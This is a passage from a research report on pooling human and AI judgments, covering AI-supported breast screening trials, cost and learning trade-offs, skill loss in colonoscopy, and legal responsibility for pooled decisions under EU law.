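Combining the two methods would have found 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with almost the same number of recalls. The saving in human readings falls from 31% when one person settles each disputed case to 19% when three do. The live reviews show that the AI helped find extra cancers, but the savings are less certain because nobody knows how first readers would behave if they knew there would often be no second reader. About a tenth of the mammograms would also still need two human readers because the AI couldn't read them.

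### Sorting cases by risk in the MASAI trial

The strongest trial of AI in screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, combined AI advice with a form of routing usually called triage; it did not test an ensemble. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

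| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. The other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

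Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings, after a negative result. They matter because finding more cancers at screening helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm later. The 12% fall in AusDoc's headline is the trial's best estimate, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but it does not show that it was better.

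The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to women. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours caught early. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone.

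The European position paper argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But many harmless tumours would fit that description too. A fall in aggressive interval cancers would be better evidence. There were fewer of these in the trial with AI support (43) than without it (59), although a gap of that size could still be due to chance.

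Radiologists in the AI group must have detected more cancers because the AI's scores and marks changed how they read mammograms. Sorting alone can't explain the gain, because if radiologists had read each mammogram exactly as before, removing second readings could only have lowered detection. MASAI is therefore good evidence that AI advice can help in a real clinic, even though such advice has a poor record in short experiments. The trial doesn't show complementarity, because no group relied on the AI alone.

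### Decision referral and the PRAIM study

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, describe decision referral, which routes mammograms to the AI or a radiologist based on the AI's confidence. Unlike learning to defer, it doesn't need a record of radiologists' past answers. According to Hospital Healthcare, in a test on past mammograms the combination had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 93.8%, both higher than the radiologist's alone, and the AI could handle 60.7% of cases automatically.

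In practice, the German programme used a more cautious version. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in a study called PRAIM. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and either or both could use software with two AI features:

- **Normal tags.** The AI labelled the mammograms it considered clearly normal, about 57% of the total.
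- **A safety net.** If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI considered it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

The safety net resembles an ensemble more than ordinary AI advice does, because the radiologist reaches a verdict before seeing the alert, and only a clear disagreement prompts a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal.

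After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a rise of 17.6%. Recalls were slightly lower in the AI group. Without the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a rise of about 8%. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This left the AI group with more healthy women, so some upward correction makes sense, but its size depends on how well the statistical model captured the radiologists' habits. Random assignment would have avoided this problem.

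Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. These abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct and may never become invasive. The rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. As in MASAI, a higher detection rate could therefore mean earlier treatment, overdiagnosis or both.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read.

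### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

In a Spanish trial called AITIC, AI cleared low-risk mammograms without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Cancer detection rose by 15% and radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, but recalls also rose by almost 15%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial used a paired design to compare this method with standard reading, rather than randomly assigning women to one or the other, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

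In a Dutch study, having radiologists read only the mammograms the AI was unsure about reduced their workload by 38% without changing detection or recalls. But Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, reports that radiologists also made more mistakes on those mammograms. Routing by the AI's confidence saves people time on easy cases, but it doesn't send them the cases they are especially good at.

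### Comparing the designs

The table compares each design with double reading by two radiologists in the same study.

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found | Recalls | Radiologists' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one reader | +4% | −4% | First-stage readings halved, 21% more discussions |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Became a third reader | +8% | +5% | Same first-stage readings, 46% more discussions |
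| German third-reader study | Replaced one reader | About +5% | +2% | First-stage readings halved, 32% more discussions |
| German third-reader study | Became a third reader | +10% | +22% | Same first-stage readings, 61% more discussions |
| GEMINI (partly simulated) | Replaced some second readings and flagged extra cases | +10% | −1% | 19% to 31% fewer readings |
| MASAI (randomised) | Sorted cases and supported readers | +29% | 2.2% of women, up from 2.0% | 44% fewer readings |
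| PRAIM | Tagged normal cases and raised alerts | +18% | −2.5% | Radiologists still read every case |
| AITIC | Cleared low-risk cases and supported readers | +15% | +15% | Two-thirds of cases unread |

(The MASAI recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*.)

Comparisons within a study are the most reliable. In both studies that tested a third reader, adding the AI found more cancers than replacing a radiologist with it, but the difference was only 3% to 5%, and adding it led to more recalls and required twice as many first-stage readings. A programme short of radiologists would therefore have good reason to prefer replacement, though one with enough staff and a willingness to recall more women might keep both radiologists and add the AI.

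Comparisons between studies are much weaker. The 29% gain in MASAI does not show that triage is better than the independent AI reader that gave a 4% gain in Stockholm, because the programmes used different AI systems and thresholds and started from different levels of performance. For example, pairs of radiologists recalled 2.9% of women in Stockholm and 4.5% in the German third-reader study. MASAI and AITIC also gave radiologists AI support while they read, so their results can't isolate the effect of triage.

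An Australian simulation, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, comes closer to a fair test because it ran five designs on the same set of past mammograms. Using the AI as a second reader and using it to filter out cases it was confident about both improved on current screening, raising sensitivity by 1.9% to 2.5% and reducing human readings by 48% to 81%. When the simulation allowed for people leaning towards the AI's answer, designs with a single reader did better, but those with several did worse because readers who all follow the AI no longer correct one another.

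No published trial appears to have randomly assigned women to pooling or triage. MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, and its control group had no AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, found only one randomised trial that had shown increased detection, in one country and with one AI system.

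A direct trial would need to use the same AI in both groups, set the thresholds to produce similar recall rates, and give radiologists AI support in both groups or in neither. It could compare detection and reading time fairly quickly, but comparing interval cancer rates would be much harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one MASAI observed (1.55 compared with 1.76 per 1,000), it would need almost 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

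## Cost, effort, learning and responsibility

A firm that pools human and AI decisions pays for two judgments on every case, and the extra accuracy isn't always worth the money. Choudhary and colleagues argue that pooling also has practical advantages, because firms can easily monitor and reverse it, and people keep their skills by continuing to judge every case.

### The break-even rule

An extra judgment pays for itself if

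gain in accuracy × value of a correct decision > cost of the extra judgment

The value of a correct decision is how much better off the firm is when it decides correctly instead of wrongly. In these two invented examples, an AI model currently decides alone, and adding a person would raise accuracy by two percentage points.

| | Removing fake reviews | Hiring an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a correct decision | $1 | $40,000 |
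| Expected benefit of the extra judgment | $0.02 | $800 |
| Cost of the person's judgment | $0.25 | $150 |
| Value at which pooling breaks even | $12.50 | $7,500 |

The website should leave the reviews to the AI, while the employer should pay for the manager's time. But if moderators already read every review, the extra judgment is the AI's, which might cost a tenth of a cent and easily be worth it. Adding an AI to existing staff is therefore easier to justify than keeping a person alongside an AI that could decide alone. Where one kind of error does more harm than the other, as in cancer screening, the firm has to value missed cases and false alarms separately.

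A second judgment can improve accuracy only when it changes the decision. If the person changes 5% of the AI's decisions and is right in 70% of those cases, accuracy rises by 5% × (70% − 30%), or two percentage points. The firm also pays for the person's judgments in the other 95% of cases, where the decision stays the same.

The confirmation tree avoids some of this waste by calling a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior experts as tiebreakers. In five of their datasets, they sorted people into thirds by accuracy. When someone from the top third broke the ties, decisions were 17 points more accurate than with AI advice if the first person was from the bottom third, and 5.6 points more accurate if the first person was from the top third. If a junior judgment costs $10, a senior one costs $30 and a third of cases need a tiebreaker,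 the tree costs $20 per case plus the cost of the AI. Having the senior expert judge every case would cost $30 per case.

Choudhary and colleagues note that above some threshold of accuracy, a better prediction may have no economic value, and that AI alone may then be good enough even if people have private information. For example, if a shop orders stock in boxes of 50, a drop in its typical forecasting error from 10 units to 9 will rarely change its order.

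Judging a case independently doesn't always take longer than judging it with AI advice. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* is a meta-analysis of studies in which radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans. Radiologists who read the scan first and then reviewed the AI's marks took about 78 seconds longer per case than without AI, while those who saw the marks from the start took about 11 seconds less. Neither difference was statistically significant. In an ensemble, the radiologist reads the scan once without reviewing the AI's marks, but someone may have to settle disagreements.

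### What a record of both answers shows

An ensemble produces a separate answer from each member, so a firm that learns the outcomes can see how each would have done alone. If the model's accuracy falls after a change in the market, the firm will see this in the record and can go back to relying on its managers. This works well for sales forecasts and share prices, because the firm learns the outcome whatever it decides. It works badly for hiring because, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, managers never observe the performance of people they don't hire.

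Suppose a manager and a model judge 1,000 applicants and disagree about 200. Only the manager favours 100 of these, of whom 60 would succeed in the job. Only the model favours the other 100, of whom 40 would succeed. The manager is therefore right about 120 of the disputed applicants and the model about 80. They agree on the other 800, so the manager is four percentage points more accurate overall. Whether the firm can discover this depends on its aggregation rule.

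| What the firm does with disputed applicants | Number hired | What their performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all | 0 | Nothing about who is more accurate |
| Follows the manager | 100 | Manager right about 60, model about 40 |
| Follows the model | 100 | Manager right about 60, model about 40 |
| Tosses a coin | About 100 | Manager right about 60, model about 40 |
| Hires them all | 200 | Manager right about 120, model about 80 |

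A firm that hires only when the manager and the model both say yes can't learn which of them picks better, because both approved every recruit and their picks therefore have the same success rate. If the firm follows only one of them, it sees how that one's disputed picks turn out but not the other's. In this example, either group of disputed picks would lead to the same conclusion, but a firm couldn't know that in advance.

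Averaging scores makes the comparison even harder because the disputed applicants who get hired are mostly those whom one member liked very much, and they may do better or worse than the others. A coin toss avoids this bias because it picks a representative half of each group. But the firm would also hire some people whom the better judge would have rejected, so it might toss a coin for only a small share of disputed applicants.

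Choudhary and colleagues describe the wider problem as a trade-off between exploiting current beliefs and exploring alternatives. A firm that only hires people it already believes in can get stuck hiring one type of candidate. They also cite work by Piezunka and others showing that the aggregation rule that makes the best decisions now may not produce the most useful feedback. The problem is milder in medical screening because a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, though it may take years.

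### Whether people keep their skills

Returning to human judgment is possible only if people can still do the job. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an ensemble protects people's ability because they keep making the same decisions, whereas people replaced by a machine lose practice.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and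 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. However, the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection.

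*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportional drop as in the main result. The detection rate for advanced adenomas didn't change, but these were rare, with about 49 before and 41 after.

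A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
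|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure. When the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group did about as well after the AI as before it. By then they had also gained more than a year of experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

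Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation easily. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, detection without AI held up over three years while doctors kept using AI for other patients.

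All three studies involve AI that marks possible growths while the doctor is looking. No published study appears to have tested whether people keep their skills when a formula pools their independent judgments with an AI's. The closest evidence comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in which 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could get an AI hint for a small penalty. The 75 people who took no hints improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correct placements per minute, while those who took hints reached 3.42. People who spent a larger share of the middle period working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the analysis accounted for this, the number of hints made no clear difference.

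An ensemble requires that kind of independent work on every case, so the result supports Choudhary and colleagues' argument. But people chose how long to work alone, and keener participants may have worked longer and learned more. In the randomised part of the experiment, people with cheap hints improved by 1.32 placements per minute and people with no hints by 1.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants also saw the correct solution after every puzzle. A manager who judges hundreds of applicants but never learns how most of them would have performed has little chance to improve.

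### Being one input among several

People may also take less care over a judgment that a formula will combine with someone else's. In the earlier sales example, the model's typical error was 10, and averaging its forecasts with the manager's reduced the error to 8.9. If the manager put in less effort and their own typical error rose from 12 to 15, the average's error would rise to 10.2, and the firm would do better to use the model alone.

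Psychologists call it social loafing when people try less hard in a group than alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of each board. But of five defects that the robot had missed, people working with it found 3.3 on average and people working alone found 4.2. Those working with the robot seem to have looked just as long but paid less attention, which a manager would find hard to notice.

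These participants were checking boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected, so they had reason to expect few defects. Similarly, the studies cited in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found that people reduced their effort when AI predictions were confident. Members of an ensemble don't see each other's answers, so people can't adjust their effort to the AI's confidence in each case, but they could still relax if they know that the AI is usually right.

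*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* suggests that inspectors may loaf even when they don't see each other's findings, because individual contributions are hard to evaluate and seem redundant. An ensemble can remove the first reason by scoring each member's recorded answers, if the outcomes become known. Individual scoring would also discourage exaggeration. Without it, a manager who wants a final forecast of 120 and expects the model to forecast 100 can answer 140 so that the average is 120.

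Pooling can be unpleasant for the people whose judgments go into it. *When Humans and AI Work in Parallel* (Diebel, Stein and Benlian, 2025) examined how ensembling affects workers. *Facets of Human–AI Collaboration* (Diebel) reports that combining a human-resources manager's hiring decision with an AI's can leave the manager less satisfied with the process, and that damage to the manager's sense of competence is an important reason. Choudhary and colleagues had suggested that working alongside an AI might motivate people to learn to keep up with it. Both could be true, since someone who feels threatened may work harder and enjoy the work less.

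The people affected by the decisions seem to mind pooling less than delegation. In another of Diebel's studies, employees considered a decision less fair when a manager delegated it to an AI than when the manager made it alone, and they trusted the manager less. Pooling the manager's decision with the AI's did not have this effect.

### Who answers for a pooled decision

An ensemble can reach a decision that no person supports. In the earlier hiring example, the model's high score led the firm to hire a candidate whom the manager would have rejected. If the hire goes badly, it makes little sense to blame the manager. The firm is still answerable for the decision, and whoever chose the aggregation rule has more control over the outcome than either the manager or the model.

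People may feel more responsible when they work with an AI than when they work with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people paired with an AI rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8 for people paired with another person, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings also varied more among people paired with an AI, so a firm's staff may disagree about who is responsible.

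European law makes a purely mechanical average risky in important decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output in a particular case. A manager who contributes half of an average can influence the result but can't disregard the model, so an average that nobody can set aside probably falls short. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

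The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Averaging one examiner's rating with an algorithm's score, as Phillips and colleagues did, would not meet this requirement, however accurate the average was.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can make such decisions only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent, and must usually let the person concerned contest the result and ask for human intervention. It isn't obvious that Article 22 covers a pooled decision, since a person has also judged the case. But under European regulators' guidance, human involvement takes a decision outside the article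 only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority to change the decision.

The weights could therefore matter legally. Under the log-odds rule, a person paired with a more accurate model can never outvote it, so the person's involvement looks like a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A firm whose pooled score almost always matches the model's decision could face a similar argument.

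*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* argues that ensembles of people and AI suit many public decisions because neither has a clear advantage in legitimacy, effectiveness or legality. That argument is more convincing if an official can explain and change the result.

The simplest remedy is to give a named person the power to override the pooled answer, but this can reduce accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' breast-screening study, people who reviewed the disputed cases removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers. The confirmation tree fits the legal requirements better because at least one person has independently reached every final decision, and two people who agree can always overrule the AI. But the first person can't overrule it alone, so a firm would still need to decide who can step in when that person and the AI agree on an answer that turns out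 to be wrong.
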